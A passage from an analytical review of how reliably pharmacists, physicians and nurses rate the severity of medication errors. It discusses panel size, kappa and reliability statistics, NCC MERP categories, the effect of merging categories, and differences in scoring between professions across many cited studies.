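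English hospitals provide a second example of restricted range. Fahmy, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of two methods of assessing the potential clinical importance*, had two pharmacists and two nurses score 155 errors in intravenous infusions by the same method. Mean scores ranged from 0 to 4.75, with 89% of the errors minor and none severe. These researchers, too, took their panel size from Dean and Barber's calculation.

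Scores with a low G can still be useful. If most errors on a ward are similarly severe, a panel cannot rank them well, but the hospital loses little by getting the order wrong. A low G matters more when the hospital wants to pick out the few dangerous errors.

### How the middle band fills up

The Brazilian mean of 5.2 is near the centre of the moderate band, which runs from 3 to 7. With a standard deviation of 1.2, most cases had to fall within that band.

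Averaging also moves disputed cases into the moderate category. For a panel of four to call an error severe, its scores must add up to more than 28. If one judge gives it a 4, the other three must average more than 8. An error that two judges score 2 and two judges score 9 has a mean of 5.5 and counts as moderate, although none of the four thought it moderate. An error with scores of 5, 5, 6 and 6 has the same mean and also counts as moderate. A safety committee would want to treat these two errors differently, since the first calls for a discussion of what the judges saw in it. Printing the highest and lowest scores beside the mean would show the difference and take almost no effort.

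The size of the moderate band therefore depends partly on the number of judges. If scores follow a bell curve, judges are equally strict, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 (the middle row of the table), a single judge would put about 26% of cases outside the moderate band, a panel of four about 10%, and a very large panel about 4%. The real share was 17%, so the bell curve is only a rough guide. Two hospitals with identical errors could report quite different proportions of severe ones because one used more judges, and this would look like a difference in safety. The larger panel's figure would be closer to the truth.

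The Brazilian cases outside the middle band were also very close to its edges. The highest mean was 7.7, so all 17 severe errors scored within 0.7 points of the cut-off. All 18 minor errors scored within 0.4 points of theirs. If the panel had scored 0.7 points lower on average, the study would have found no severe errors, and if it had scored 0.4 points higher, it would have found no minor ones. Both shifts are close to the half a point typical of a panel of four in the worked example, so an ordinary change of judges could have produced either result.

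Noise in the individual cases adds to this. The cases with the highest means tend to be ones where the noise happened to push scores up, so the best estimate of a case's true severity lies closer to the overall mean:

best estimate = 5.2 + G × (case mean − 5.2)

If G was 0.8, the best estimate for the top case, which scored 7.7, is 7.2, and any case that scored below 7.45 is more likely moderate than severe. The lowest case scored 2.6, but its best estimate is 3.1, which is moderate. If G was 0.6, the best estimate for even the top case is 6.7, also moderate. The scores are still the best available guide to which errors were worst, but four judges were not enough here to establish the labels "minor" and "severe".

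The same caution applies to breakdowns of the 17 severe errors. Assunção-Costa and colleagues stress that 41% of them were errors of technique, but so were 41% of all the errors that the observers classified on the wards, so technique errors were no more likely than average to be severe. Timing errors are more informative, because none of the 62 that the observers recorded was severe. Insulin was involved in five of the 17 severe errors, more than any other drug. This fits its reputation as a high-risk drug, but five errors near a cut-off are weak evidence.

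### Why was the average so high?

The Brazilian mean of 5.2 is well above other results on the same scale, including the mean of 1.7 for the English infusion errors. Assunção-Costa and colleagues compare it with 2.7 in Dean and Barber's study and 3.1 in a German study of intravenous drugs. They don't know why the Brazilian mean is higher, but suggest that intravenous drugs and other high-risk medicines contributed.

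The intravenous route can't explain much of the gap, because the German and English studies covered only that route. The lowest Brazilian scores suggest that the judges were strict. In one error in the minor band, a patient received dimethicone, a remedy for trapped wind, as a tablet instead of drops. Since no case scored below 2.6, the panel gave even this error at least a quarter of the points it would give to a death. The English panel often gave scores near the bottom of the scale.

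Ordinary variation in stringency is unlikely to explain the whole 3.5-point gap between Brazil and England. With the example components, two panels of four typically differ by about 0.7 points. The Brazilian errors may really have been worse, or the written instructions may have led judges to imagine worse outcomes. Existing data could help separate these explanations, because Brazilian clinicians also scored the British validation cases. If they scored those cases two or three points higher than British clinicians did, the cause is the judges or their instructions rather than worse errors on the wards. Until someone makes that comparison, the Brazilian figure of 8.4% severe is weak evidence about whether the hospital is more dangerous than an English one.

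### One score for several errors

Grouping the 203 errors into 67 cases saved the four judges a good deal of work. They spent about 3.4 hours in total, and at the same pace 203 separate cases would have taken more than ten. The judges would probably also have stopped paying attention after reading several nearly identical cases of late doses.

Grouping the errors saves work, but every error in a group gets the same score whatever the patient's condition. One case in the moderate band is a missed 100 mg tablet of spironolactone, a diuretic. Missing it could matter a great deal to a patient with severe heart failure and very little to someone taking it for mild high blood pressure. The case description mentions neither condition, so the judges could not have told such patients apart even if they had scored each error separately.

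*Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, a Malaysian study, used a stricter grouping rule. It combined errors of the same kind only if the babies had received the same drug, had the same diagnosis and were in the same weight category. This still reduced 1,288 errors to 423 cases, about three errors per case, the same ratio as in Brazil. A larger collection contains more near-duplicates, so a small study could not expect the same reduction under such a strict rule. The Malaysian panel of six also rated most errors moderate (79.0%), and it rated 2.3% severe. Fahmy and colleagues were stricter still and combined only identical errors.

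Copying one case's score to the rest of its group also copies any mistake in that score. Suppose a case representing ten errors has a mean score of 6.9. If a different panel had given it 7.1, the number of severe errors would have risen from 17 to 27, or from 8.4% to 13.3%. If the 203 errors had been scored independently, the uncertainty range around 8.4% would be about 5% to 13%. Treating the study as 67 independent judgments widens the range to about 4% to 17%, and it would be wider still if a few groups were much larger than the rest. Neither range accounts for how strict the panel was.

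A hospital that wants to save time by copying scores within groups could check how much accuracy it would lose. It could take the five largest groups, write up three errors from each with the patient's details, and mix these 15 cases into the list. At 45 seconds a case, this would add about 11 minutes per judge. If the scores within a group differed by no more than the judges' usual noise, copying would be safe for that group. If they differed by more, the hospital would need to score that group's errors one at a time.

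## Agreement when errors are sorted into severity categories

Many researchers and hospitals ask judges to pick a category from a fixed list, such as the index of the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), instead of scoring errors from 0 to 10. The table paraphrases the wording in *NCC MERP Definition of medication error severity* and, for the first two categories, in *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*.

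| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could lead to an error |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient |
| C | Reached the patient, no harm |
| D | Extra monitoring needed, no harm |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that caused or prolonged a hospital stay |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | A near-death event, such as a cardiac arrest |
| I | Death |

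The list only roughly follows severity. Categories A and B depend on how far the error got, which a judge can usually tell from the description. A patient whose heart stops but who recovers fully belongs in H, above a patient in G who permanently loses some hearing, though many clinicians would reverse that order. The cardiac arrest will probably also prolong the first patient's hospital stay, so F fits too.

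The council designed the index for actual harm, so an error that a pharmacist catches in time is always category B, however dangerous it was. Researchers studying potential harm therefore have to change the instructions. The protocol for the English infusion study, *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, reworded the categories to describe the harm likely if nobody had intercepted the error. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior neonatologists assumed that each error had reached the baby and chose from categories C to I. Removing A and B leaves judges without the two easiest categories, so a kappa from the full index probably overstates how well they would agree on intercepted errors.

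### Written cases and hospital patients

Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider (2007), in *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors*, tested the full index on 27 written cases. They recruited judges through the user database of MEDMARX, an American error-reporting system, and 101 people completed the survey. Kappa was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81). The interval is wide even with 101 judges, probably because there were only 27 cases.

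The reported response rate of 85% is based only on the 119 people who had already agreed to take part. The letter went to 550 contacts, and 18% of them finished. Volunteers from an error-reporting system are likely to know and care more about classifying errors than most ward staff, which would raise agreement.

Forrey and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to use the index alone, a paper flowchart or a computerised one, and found no difference in kappa. Participants had complained that the category definitions were confusing. A flowchart presents the same definitions one at a time, so it can't help much if the definitions are the problem.

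Agreement was much lower when five pharmacists and five physicians applied the index to 30 possible errors involving real hospital patients. Kappa was 0.34 among the pharmacists, 0.25 among the physicians and 0.25 across all ten. These judges also had to decide whether the error had caused the patient's outcome, which is often clear in a written case. When the researchers reduced the index to two categories, harm (E to I) and no harm (A to D), kappa for all ten judges rose only to 0.36.

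In *Inter- and intra-rater reliability for classification of medication related events*, Kunac, Reith and colleagues (2006) also found low agreement, using a different scale. A paediatric clinical pharmacologist, a neonatologist and a clinical pharmacist independently reviewed 701 suspected events among children and newborns at a New Zealand hospital. They had practised on test cases and agreed on written guidelines with examples. Even so, kappa for the seven categories of seriousness ranged from 0.06 to 0.34.

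Part of the problem was that the judges differed in stringency and so used the categories at very different rates. The pharmacologist put three events in the category for treatment needed to prevent permanent impairment, and the neonatologist put 55 there, so they could agree on at most three of those 55. Kunac and colleagues calculated that, given how often each judge used each category, kappa could not have exceeded 0.63, rather than the usual maximum of 1, even if their choices had overlapped as much as possible.

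The scoring rules added another source of disagreement. If a judge classed an event as a simple medication error, it automatically counted as "not serious". If the judge classed it as a potential adverse drug event (an error that could have injured the patient), it was then rated for seriousness. The three judges barely agreed on which events were potential adverse drug events, with a kappa of 0.20, so some of the apparent disagreement about seriousness was disagreement about how to classify the event.

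### Merging categories

Forrey and colleagues raised kappa to 0.74 by reducing the nine categories to six. They combined C with D, and E with F and H. Kunac's team reduced seven categories to two, serious and not serious, and kappa rose to 0.50.

An invented example shows why this happens, and why it doesn't always happen. Two judges sort 100 errors into three categories:

| | Judge B: no harm | Judge B: temporary harm | Judge B: severe harm | Total |
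|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: no harm | 30 | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| Judge A: temporary harm | 15 | 14 | 1 | 30 |
| Judge A: severe harm | 0 | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| Total | 45 | 30 | 25 | 100 |

The judges agree on 68 of the 100 errors, and chance alone would give 35.5 agreements, so kappa is 0.325 / 0.645 = 0.50. Of the 32 disagreements, 30 are between no harm and temporary harm. Merging those two categories raises agreement to 98 errors, against 62.5 expected by chance, and kappa rises to 0.95.

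Suppose the hospital merges temporary and severe harm instead, because it wants to know whether an error would do any harm. Observed agreement rises from 68 to 70, but chance agreement rises from 35.5 to 50.5, so kappa falls to 0.39. Merging categories never lowers the number of agreements, but it raises kappa only if it removes enough disagreement to make up for the extra agreement expected by chance. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, showed that someone free to choose which categories to combine can always raise or lower kappa.

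That freedom is a reason to be cautious about the 0.74. Forrey and colleagues sensibly merged categories they thought were too similar to tell apart, but they appear to have done so after the judges had chosen among nine options. People who see only six options might divide the cases differently, so a fair test would give the shorter list to new judges.

The grouping that raises kappa also hides differences in severity. With E, F and H combined, a rash that clears up with an antihistamine lands in the same group as a cardiac arrest that the patient survives. This makes sense for studying whether patients recover, but a safety committee looking for near-deaths would have to review every case in the group again. A Finnish panel on potassium errors, discussed below, grouped errors that required life-saving treatment with permanent harm and death, so the same cardiac arrest would count as temporary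 harm in one study and severe harm in the other.

Categories can hide differences in severity even before anyone merges them. In the English infusion study, local staff put 137 of the 155 errors in category C, 17 in D and one in E. Four judges who scored the same errors from 0 to 10 rated 17 as moderate, and 11 of those were in C. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.36. Different people used the two methods, so the scales don't fully explain the low correlation, but a hospital can't use categories to rank its errors when 88% of them are in the same one.

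Researchers can account for small disagreements without merging categories by using a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two judges choose neighbouring categories. In the three-category example above, counting a one-step disagreement as half as bad as a two-step one gives a weighted kappa of 0.63. Weighting is harder to justify for the NCC MERP index, because somebody has to decide whether categories G and H are neighbours and which of them is worse.

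Discarding disputed cases is riskier. If the three neonatologists in the parenteral nutrition study each chose a different category, the researchers left the error out of the main analysis and discussed it individually. The excluded errors are the ones experts find hardest to judge, so the remaining severity figures make clinical opinion look more settled than it is.

### The review of forty tools

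Garfield, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the Severity of Prescribing Errors*, reviewed 60 papers and found 40 tools for rating severity, including adaptations. Researchers had created 18 of them for one study each. There was no account of how 19 of the tools were developed.

Seventeen tools had reliability information, but for seven this was a description without statistics. Five tools had a kappa above 0.7. Only five tools had validity information, meaning a comparison of judged with actual harm. Garfield and colleagues concluded that Forrey's six-category version of the index and Dean and Barber's 0 to 10 scale had acceptable reliability and validity.

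The review used different standards of reliability for the index and for Dean and Barber's scale. The kappa of 0.74 describes agreement between individual judges, while Dean and Barber's coefficient of 0.8 describes the mean of four. A single judge on their scale has a reliability of about 0.50 to 0.57, which would fail a threshold of 0.7. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of the original nine-category index rises from 0.61 for one judge to 0.86 for four, provided that the panel reports the share of votes in each category. The review called the nine-category version less reliable than the six-category one, but four judges using it would exceed the 0.8 that Dean and Barber accepted. These figures don't show that the index is better than the scale, because the cases and statistics differ, as Garfield and colleagues acknowledge. But whether a tool passes depends heavily on whether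 the reviewer assesses the reliability of one judge or of a panel.

When validity was tested, judgments of potential harm matched actual harm 74% of the time with the original index and 81% to 84% with the merged version. Some of that gain is automatic, because mismatches between two categories become matches when those categories are merged.

Franklin, who co-wrote the 1999 scale, was also one of the review's four authors and checked its data tables. The review names this as a potential source of bias, although its formal statement declares no directly relevant conflicts. It recommends her scale for research, partly because of its larger test sample, but that sample had more errors (50 against 27) and fewer judges (30 against 101). The other argument, that a continuous scale permits more powerful statistics, is more convincing. The review recommends the merged index for clinical practice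 mainly because of results from volunteers who scored written cases. Staff who used the nine-category index on real patients reached less than half the volunteers' kappa on the same nine categories.

The review also offers weak evidence that judges agree less about potential harm than about actual harm. An older American scale, published by Folli and colleagues in 1987, had a kappa of 0.67 to 0.89 for actual harm in one study and 0.32 to 0.37 for potential harm in another. The studies used different judges and different cases, so the comparison is only a rough one. The low kappas also understate how well the judges agreed. Kunac and colleagues report that the 0.37 came from judges who agreed on 85% of cases when separating life-threatening errors from the rest. Those two figures imply that chance agreement was about 76%, which left little room for the judges to agree more often than chance.

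### Does training make judges accurate?

Three paediatric pharmacists in Australia agreed more closely than any other judges in this section. For *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, they rated potential harm in five categories adapted from the NCC MERP index. During training they reviewed the same patient records separately, then met to discuss their differences. The researchers treated the most experienced pharmacist as the gold standard and began collecting data only after a reliability check. The lowest kappa for severity was 0.76 in that check and 1.0 when it was repeated a year later.

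Perfect agreement among the three pharmacists about potential harm to a child is a little suspicious, because experts who independently predict what might have happened should sometimes differ. It suggests that the pharmacists had settled on common rules, such as which kinds of overdose go in which category. If the most experienced pharmacist's rules were wrong, the training would have taught the other two to make the same mistakes.

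A separate panel partly checked the pharmacists' ratings against actual harm. It examined 368 errors that the pharmacists had put in category 3 (temporary harm requiring intervention) or higher and that had reached the patient, and found that 40 of them (11%) had caused harm. The pharmacists may have rated errors too severely, but the records were poor evidence of harm. Staff had apparently not noticed more than 80% of all the prescribing errors, so they seldom ordered the tests that would have revealed harm, and the panel generally treated missing documentation as no harm. The panel didn't review errors in categories 1 and 2, so the study can't show whether errors with higher ratings did more harm.

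Rules that rate every type of error too severely, like a strict panel, would do little to distort a trial's comparison. They would distort it if they were too harsh on one type of error and the mix of errors changed. In the first 70 days after the hospital introduced electronic prescribing, the rate of errors in category 3 or higher rose by 62%, and duplicate prescriptions rose by 82%. If the rules overrated duplicates, they would have exaggerated the rise in serious errors. Errors that caused actual harm rose only from 1.45 to 1.55 per 1,000 orders, but with 40 such errors in all, the study could have missed a substantial increase.

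Finnish data show that two groups can differ widely in their severity ratings when they haven't trained together. Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen (2026), in *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards*, selected 47 potassium errors from 11 years of intensive care reports. Head nurses had classified the harm when the reports came in. Seven experts in intensive care or medication safety later rated the same errors, and the panel's median rating matched the original classification on 25 of the 47 (kappa = 0.34).

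Kurttila and colleagues write that the panel gave most errors a higher rating, and conclude that potassium errors may be more serious than the reports suggest. Their table of individual errors supports this less strongly. The panel rated 13 errors higher than the head nurses had and six lower, and the head nurses had marked the other three mismatches as "not known". If each disagreement were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 6 would occur about one time in six.

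Eight of the 13 upgrades were errors that the nurses had classed as no harm, which could not be downgraded. Among the 23 errors they had classed as minor or moderate, the panel rated five higher and six lower. The researchers also deliberately included errors for which the person reporting had described consequences but the classifier had recorded no harm. The panel may well have been right to upgrade some of these, but such errors provide little evidence about the other reports.

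The experts agreed with one another far more than they did with the nurses. The paper reports that they reached consensus on 42 of the 47 errors, using broader categories that combined minor and moderate harm. Five of the 42 qualified because the middle half of the ratings lay close together, even though only four of the seven experts chose the same broad category. The panel reached consensus on 37 errors by the simpler rule of at least 70% agreement. Merging minor and moderate harm would remove only two of the 22 mismatches with the nurses, so the broader categories don't explain the gap.

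The nurses and the experts may have been judging different things. The nurses recorded what had happened to a patient on their own unit, while several of the experts' categories described what an error "may have" caused. These judgments are most likely to differ when an error is dangerous but leaves the patient unhurt, as can happen when potassium is given at the wrong concentration, typically in a solution too strong for a small vein. Agreement was lowest for these errors, with the groups matching on three of 13 (kappa −0.12). For omitted potassium they matched on five of six (kappa 0.76), but there were too few errors to establish a difference between types.

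Judges can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with one another. A year after the original review, Kunac's three judges each re-sorted 100 events by type, and all three were consistent with their earlier choices despite their poor agreement with one another. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, an expert team reviewed 25 patients twice, a year apart. Kappa for whether a drug had harmed the patient was 0.74 between the team's two reviews, compared with 0.24 between different raters. Both results concern the type or presence of an event rather than its severity, but they show that a judge's consistency is poor evidence of accuracy.

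The usual agreement checks can't distinguish accurate scoring from a shared habit. In *Prescribing errors in children*, one pharmacist reviewed every patient and a second reviewed a random 5%, both following the same manual. A high kappa from such a check shows that two people interpret the manual similarly. A hospital could learn more by training two teams separately, each under its own senior clinician, and having both score the same 50 errors. If members of each team agreed with one another but the two teams disagreed, the training had mostly taught them local rules. The 50 should also include some errors with known outcomes, which could reveal mistakes that both teams share.

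## Pharmacists, physicians and nurses compared as judges

Pharmacists, physicians and nurses train separately, and each spend years learning from their own colleagues. If members of one profession score errors less consistently, a panel needs more of them to be equally reliable. If they are stricter, the hospital will count more errors as serious, however many judges it uses.

### Two pharmacists or three physicians

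*Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events* (Anatchkova, Harik and colleagues, 2013) reported on nine American clinicians who all rated the same 400 cases. The cases were of eight types, with 50 of each, including medication events, falls, infections caught during care and surgical events. The judges were physicians, nurses and pharmacists with three levels of experience in evaluating such events. After a standard training session, they used the Harm Scale of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The scale measures actual rather than potential harm, and its levels are no harm, mild, moderate and severe harm, and death.

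*Measuring Harm in Health Care* (Walsh, Harik and colleagues, 2017) almost certainly uses the same ratings as the conference report. Nine of that report's ten authors co-wrote the later paper, both cover the same eight types of case, and in both, pharmacists were slightly more consistent than physicians or nurses.

Walsh and colleagues put that difference in terms of panel size. Two pharmacists could replace three physicians and still reach a reliability of 0.83. The inverse Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of one judge from each profession:

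pharmacist: r = 0.83 / (2 − 0.83) = 0.71

physician: r = 0.83 / (3 − 2 × 0.83) = 0.62

The conference report's projection fits these values. It gave an average reliability of 0.85 with more than two judges, which corresponds to 0.65 for a single judge if the panel has three.

If a panel of physicians must be 1.5 times as large as a panel of pharmacists to be equally reliable, the noise variance in a physician's ratings must be 1.5 times that in a pharmacist's. One unusual physician could account for that difference. If two of the three physicians were exactly as noisy as the pharmacists and the third had 2.5 times their noise variance, the physicians' average would be 1.5 times the pharmacists'. The 400 cases are enough to measure these nine judges well, but not to show how much other pharmacists and physicians differ.

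The same problem affects the results on experience. Expert judges were slightly more consistent than the others, but reliability did not always rise with experience. The nine judges were spread over three professions and three levels of experience, so the "expert nurse" is probably a single person. A larger survey on the same federal scale, *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015), found a modest benefit from experience. Kappa among hospital quality and safety managers was 0.47 overall and 0.58 among the more experienced ones.

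A panel of two pharmacists may be a good substitute for a larger panel of pharmacists but a poorer one for a mixed panel. If Walsh and colleagues calculated reliability separately within each profession, any view that only pharmacists share would count as a real difference between cases. In the earlier example, where 1 of the 5 units of remainder is shared within a profession, a single pharmacist's reliability would appear to be 0.64 instead of 0.55.

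Walsh and colleagues also estimated that a single judge would have miscategorised about 5% of reviews for severe harm. The number of mistakes this implies depends on whether the 5% is a share of the severe cases or of all cases. If 40 of the 400 cases were severe, 5% of the severe cases would be two mistakes, while 5% of all cases would be 20, half the number of severe cases. Either way, the benchmark must come from the ratings themselves, so the 5% excludes mistakes that all the judges shared.

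### How a kappa of 0.51 fits with a reliability of 0.85

Anatchkova and colleagues reported an overall kappa of only 0.51, moderate by most guides, for the same ratings that the 0.85 describes. A reader might conclude from the kappa alone that the scale was mediocre, or from the 0.85 alone that the judges hardly disagreed.

They used a version of kappa that assumes a guessing judge would pick every level equally often. With five levels, chance agreement is 0.2, so a kappa of 0.51 means that two judges chose the same level in 61% of cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.51).

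Part of the gap between 0.51 and 0.85 comes from averaging, because 0.85 is the reliability of the three judges' mean score. If the judges used all five levels equally often and disagreed at random, the reliability of one judge would equal the kappa of 0.51, and the reliability of the three judges' mean score would be 0.76.

The rest probably comes from the size of the judges' disagreements. Unlike kappa, the analysis of variance gives much less weight to a one-level disagreement than to a larger one. Suppose the levels are numbered from 0 to 4 and, out of 100 cases, two judges agree on 61, differ by one level on 32 and by two on 7 (this split is invented). The average squared difference is 0.32 + 0.07 × 4 = 0.60. Half of that, 0.30, is the noise variance of one judge, including differences in stringency. If one judge's ratings have a total variance of 0.90, that judge's reliability is (0.90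 − 0.30)/0.90, or 0.67.

| Pattern of disagreement | Kappa | Reliability of one judge | Reliability of three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random over five equally used levels | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Mostly one level apart | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The lower row comes close to both published figures. Respondents to the 2015 survey had trouble telling moderate harm from mild or severe harm, which supports the idea that near misses were common. Anatchkova and colleagues found the least agreement on mild harm and the most on death. This is expected when judges rate actual harm, since they can presumably see in the case description that a patient died.

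The 0.85 is an average over eight types of case, so a hospital reviewing medication errors shouldn't rely on it. Agreement on severity was lowest for medication events and blood transfusions, and the conference report calls it "fair". Common guidelines, reproduced in teaching slides from the Norwegian university NTNU (2016), define "fair" as a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40. By that definition, two judges would have agreed on only 37% to 52% of the medication cases.

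If those disagreements were small and large in the same proportions as in the invented example, and the cases varied as much in severity, one judge's reliability for medication events would be about 0.55 to 0.62, and three judges would reach 0.79 to 0.83. These estimates are rough, but the single-judge range is much closer to the 0.50 to 0.57 implied by Dean and Barber's study than the headline figure is. This suggests that most of the American judges' apparent advantage came from the other types of case.

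The choice of statistic also affects which profession looks best. Anatchkova and colleagues found that agreement was moderate to good among nurses but fair to good among physicians and pharmacists. The nurses therefore did best by kappa, but the pharmacists were the most consistent in the generalizability analysis. This can happen if nurses choose the same level more often but are further apart when they differ. Suppose two nurses agree on 65 cases out of 100, differ by one level on 25 and by two on 10, while two pharmacists agree on 58 and differ by one level on the other 42. The nurses have the higher kappa, but their average squared difference is 0.65, compared with 0.42 for the pharmacists, so the mean of the nurses' scores is less reliable.

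Nurses do not always agree well on this scale either. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, a Korean study, found a kappa of 0.21 for the degree of harm and 0.28 for its duration. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training in harm assessment. That is plausible, since the three American nurses had been trained, but the studies also differed in language and cases. Because the results for nurses differ so widely, a kappa from three nurses is a poor guide to how well nurses in general agree.

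### Nurses tend to score higher than doctors

Nurses and pharmacy technicians gave higher severity scores than doctors and pharmacists in Williams and Ashcroft's study of 40 hospital staff, ten from each profession. The mean score was 19.4 for both pharmacists and doctors, 23.6 for nurses and 25 for technicians. These figures are presumably totals for the nine errors, in which case nurses scored each error on average about 0.47 of a level higher than doctors did, and technicians about 0.62 higher.

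Because hospitals report nationally on the scale that Williams and Ashcroft tested, a gap like this could distort comparisons between hospitals. A hospital where nurses file most reports would appear to have worse errors than one where pharmacists do. Doctors' answers suggest they would also file fewer reports. Their mean score for likelihood of reporting was 27.9, while nurses and pharmacists both scored just over 36. Pharmacists gave the same severity ratings as doctors on average but were much more willing to report, so doctors' reluctance can't be explained simply by their thinking the errors less serious.

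Ratings also varied widely within each profession and between the two occasions, so the averages are a poor guide to the score a particular nurse or doctor would give.

In *Reliability of clinical impact grading by healthcare professionals* (2017), Bourne, Shulman and colleagues asked 30 critical-care doctors, pharmacists and nurses at five British hospital trusts to grade the clinical impact of 50 prescribing errors on a five-point scale. Nurses again gave the highest grades, 0.53 of a point above doctors and 0.28 above pharmacists. Pharmacists graded the errors 0.25 above doctors.

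The same people also graded 55 "optimisation" cases, in which someone improved a patient's drug treatment. Doctors again gave the lowest scores, but this time pharmacists scored slightly higher than nurses (0.50 and 0.39 above doctors, respectively). Pharmacists may value these cases more because much of their work consists of such improvements. A hospital therefore can't correct for profession by subtracting a fixed amount from every nurse's score, because the right amount depends on the kind of case.

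Bourne and colleagues report P values below 0.001 for all three gaps on the error cases, which seems too low for the smallest gap. If there were ten people in each profession, a gap of 0.25 could produce such a low P value only if the average grades of people in the same profession had a standard deviation of about 0.15 or less. Clinicians usually differ more than that. The example components correspond to a standard deviation of 0.4 on a five-point scale. With that much variation, the gap between pharmacists and doctors could easily be due to chance, but the gap between nurses and doctors would still be about three times its standard error. The analysis may have treated repeated grades from one person as if they came from different people.

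They also measured reliability within each profession, finding coefficients for error cases of 0.89 for pharmacists, 0.83 for doctors and 0.74 for nurses. A single pharmacist with a reliability of 0.89 would be more reliable than Dean and Barber's panel of four, so these coefficients more probably describe the mean of a whole group. If each group had ten members, the figures convert as follows.

| Profession | Reported coefficient | Implied reliability of one judge | Judges needed for 0.8 |
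|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 0.89 | 0.45 | 5 |
| Doctors | 0.83 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Nurses | 0.74 | 0.22 | 15 |

The nurses' coefficient was only 0.43 for optimisation cases. Pharmacists were the most consistent on either reading of the numbers, as they were in the American study. They also agreed with one another more than physicians did in *Reliability of the assessment of preventable adverse drug events*, the study of real hospital patients described in the previous section. Three studies with the same result are better evidence than one, but pharmacists could agree more because they share a way of thinking about drugs, which would not make them more accurate.

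Pharmacists can still differ greatly from one another in how severely they rate problems. *Medication-related problems identified by community pharmacists* compares ratings from pharmacists in two Australian trials with an independent pharmacist's ratings of the same problems. In one trial, the pharmacists rated 99 of 354 problems (28.0%) as high severity, while the independent pharmacist gave that rating to two.

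The disagreement even changes which trial appears to have had more severe problems. The trial pharmacists rated 68% of problems in the first trial as moderate or high severity, against 42% in the second, while the figures from the independent ratings were 49% and 68%. The trial pharmacists may have known more about the patients, or they may have taken the problems more seriously because they had found them themselves. Either way, the gap within this profession is larger than any gap between professions that Bourne and colleagues reported.

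### Why the 1999 study found no effect of profession

Dean and Barber concluded in 1999 that a judge's profession did not matter, which seems to conflict with the later British studies. The best explanation is that the studies measured different things, since the generalizability coefficient (G) does not change if one profession scores every error higher than another by the same amount.

Dean and Barber's analysis could have detected a difference in level between professions, but it would have looked small. In Bourne's study, after conversion to the 0 to 10 scale, pharmacists scored errors about 0.6 points higher than doctors did, and nurses scored them about 1.3 points higher than doctors did. Differences of that size add a variance of about 0.4, which is about 3% of the total variance of 12 in the example components. A researcher comparing sources of variance would reasonably call that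 negligible, but a gap of 1.3 points is large enough to move many errors across a cut-off.

The type of scale is a less convincing explanation. The two British studies that found a marked gap used a short list of levels, while Dean and Barber used a scale from 0 to 10. But Anatchkova and colleagues' American judges also used a short list, of five levels, and profession contributed little to the variance in their scores. Anatchkova and colleagues looked at shares of variance, as Dean and Barber did, whereas the two British studies compared means.

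The choice of cases could explain part of Williams and Ashcroft's result. With only nine errors, a few that worry nurses in particular can raise the nurses' average. If 1 of the 5 units of remainder is shared within a profession, the gap between two professions would typically be about 0.5 points on the 0 to 10 scale with nine cases, and 0.2 with 50. The observed gap between nurses and doctors corresponds to about 1.2 points, and Bourne and colleagues found a similar one with 50 errors, so the small number of cases can't fully explain it. Williams and Ashcroft recruited from a general teaching hospital, so their gap probably isn't due to critical-care staff differing more than other clinicians.

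A profession's average score also depends on which judges happen to be chosen. With the example components, two groups of ten drawn from equally strict professions would typically differ by about 0.45 points. A study with groups of that size could easily miss a true gap of half a point, or find one that doesn't exist. Gaps of 1.2 and 1.3 points in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, so nurses probably score errors somewhat higher than doctors in British hospitals. A researcher with access to the individual scores from the Bath study could test this further by comparing the three professions' averages.

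### What a mixed panel can and can't do

Bourne and colleagues take the differences between professions as a reason to include several of them on a panel. If a large group of doctors gave an error a mean score of 4.5, the gaps found in that study would put the pharmacists' mean at 5.1 and the nurses' at 5.8. A panel of four doctors would tend to score the error below 5, Kirwan's cut-off for clinical significance, while a panel of four nurses would score it above. A panel of one doctor, one nurse and two pharmacists would score it about 5.1.

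A mixed panel's mean score is a compromise between professions, and the scores do not show that it is more accurate than a single profession's. Physicians may underestimate severity because they rarely see the effects of an error on the ward. Nurses may overestimate it because they remember the patients who deteriorated. If the physicians' scores are accurate, adding a nurse who scores higher makes the mean less accurate. The mean also depends on the number of judges from each profession, which is usually decided by who is available.

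Mixing professions on a panel is easier to justify when they notice different things. A pharmacist may know that a drug interaction is dangerous, while a nurse knows how soon staff would spot the symptoms. The mean of their scores then draws on more information than either has alone. If they agree about what would happen and disagree only about whether to call it moderate or severe, mixing adds no information. A hospital could find out which is the case by asking judges to write down the outcome they expect beside each score.

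For most purposes, a hospital doesn't need to know which profession is right if it keeps the panel the same. Replacing one of the two pharmacists with a nurse halfway through a study would raise later scores by about 0.2 points. Replacing any judge with another from the same profession would typically raise or lower them by about 0.35 points, because some judges are stricter than others. Matching the new judge's profession to the old one's is therefore less important than having the new judge score some of the earlier cases, so that the hospital can measure the change.

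## Yes-or-no verdicts by thirty physicians, and the effect of discussion

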